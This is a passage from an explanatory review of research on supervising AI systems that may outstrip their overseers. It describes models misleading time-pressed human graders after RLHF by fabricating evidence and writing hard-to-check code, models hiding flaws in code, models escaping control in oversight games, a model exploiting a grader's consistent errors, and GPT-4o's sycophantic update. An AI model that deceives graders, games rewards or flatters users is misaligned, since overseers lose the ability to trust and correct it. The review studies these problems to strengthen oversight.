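Engels and colleagues had models of different strength play four games, then estimated how likely the best chain of overseers was to succeed when the overall gap in strength was 400 points. The estimates were 13.5 percent for the deception game Mafia, 10 percent for finding hidden flaws in code, 9.4 percent for preventing an AI's escape in a simulation, and 51.7 percent for debate. The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

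A more favourable finding for debate was that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters weren't noticeably better at winning. In the code game, stronger attackers did gain an advantage, mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked rather than because they hid them better. These were simplified games between models instructed to deceive. No people took part, and models have since become much stronger, so the percentages poorly predict how well people would supervise current systems.

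### Do models learn to mislead people?

All the methods above aim to prevent a model from winning approval for bad work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could cause this problem. They used reward models to score answers to questions about long texts. For programming, they imitated human checking by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. People then judged answers from before and after training.

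| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions, reward model from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often in all three cases, although it was hardly more accurate. On the text questions, the models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people were likely to try, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

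The participants had three minutes per text question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the experiment tested how people perform under time pressure, not whether they can supervise work that no expert can grade.

Later criticism weakened the result further. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A forum post about the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that an AI model flagged truncated inputs and other possible errors, which nobody had yet checked. The critics dispute that this study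 observed models learning to mislead, but they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to do so.

A clearer example comes from a released product, though it involves flattery rather than hidden mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied approvingly. The problem with that answer was obvious, so the case shows that approval can be a bad training target even when grading is easy. It doesn't show how often experts would miss a serious error in difficult work.

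### Does training need a human anchor?

Some researchers think people must always have the final say over AI graders, while others see human judgment as one of the weak points. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what makes a grade correct.

Arnal and colleagues argue for using human graders on questions with no single right answer, because such work still has a professional standard that practitioners can recognise. Experts wrote answers to 33 of the study's business questions. Other experts, who didn't know the source of each answer, ranked the human answers above every model's in 74 percent of direct rankings. The human answers also met the combined checklist and quality standard 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.9 percent for the best model on the full set of questions. This second comparison is less fair, because the people who wrote the answers had also written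 the questions and checklists.

These experts often disagreed about which model's answer was better, which is a reason to ask several of them. The standard would still come from experts, because a model that predicts what executives value has to learn it from executives.

The argument for an anchor on factual questions is that models can share errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor. Carro and colleagues raise similar concerns about fully automated training, and their panels of identical judges show how agreement can hide a mistake. The factor-of-two limit that Dorner and colleagues proved is another reason a grader no better than the model it evaluates still needs correct labels from elsewhere.

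Correct labels can also come from sources other than people, such as proof checkers and experiments. Kenton and colleagues kept an AI judge useful throughout training without showing it any correct answers. But their judge and the model it supervised were closely related, and they warn that supervision across a wider gap in ability could fail in other ways. They also needed an answer key to confirm that their method had worked.

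Liu and colleagues offer evidence for the opposing view, that people are too easily swayed for grading to rely on their judgment. But automated judges can be swayed too. Kenton and colleagues' judge favoured long critiques, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments people gained more from debate than weaker models did. Replacing people with models therefore doesn't remove the problem, although models can read all of a long text in a few seconds, which hurried people can't.

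Another argument against human grading is that it limits how good a model can become. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model can exploit the errors of a supervisor who can't evaluate its work accurately. Suppose a tax adviser grades a model's answers and is wrong about 10 percent of the questions, always in the same way. A model that answers every question correctly gets 90 percent of the possible reward, while one that copies her mistakes gets all of it. Training on her grades would push the accurate model to get worse. This argument applies to any grader with consistent errors, including an AI, but not when the grader's preference is itself the standard.

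Elasky and colleagues make the more practical objection that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels describe the work of an earlier version of the model. To keep up, people would have to grade during training, which would bring back the delays that made developers turn to software.

One compromise is to rely on a few trusted human judgments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes mathematical versions of debate in which an algorithm does most of the checking and needs only a small number of such judgments to catch a false claim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing methods assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about the parts that matter.

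*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tries to allow for human error by counting both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check wrong. If those rates are 30 and 10 percent, a false claim survives one check at most 40 percent of the time, and five independent checks at most about 1 percent of the time. A few judgments can therefore be enough if the errors are independent, but repeating the check doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake each time or everyone misunderstands the same point.

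A direct test would be to train copies of one model on problems whose answers are known but hidden from everyone involved in the training. One copy would learn from human verdicts, another from AI graders alone, and a third from AI graders corrected with a few hundred carefully checked human verdicts. The experimenter would then repeat the test with weaker and weaker supervisors. If accuracy collapsed without the human verdicts but held with them, the case for using them to anchor AI graders would be much stronger. If adding more human verdicts soon stopped helping, a small set would be enough. Each experiment described here supplies only part of such a test. Kenton and colleagues trained models without human judges, and Carro and colleagues used human judges but didn't train any models.

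For the 40-country tax plan, the hidden answer might be the tax authorities' eventual rulings. A developer could have supervisors judge many such plans now and compare their verdicts with the rulings years later. No ruling will settle questions about what people want. The closest substitute is to give people more time, better information and the strongest opposing arguments, and see whether they stand by their first verdicts.
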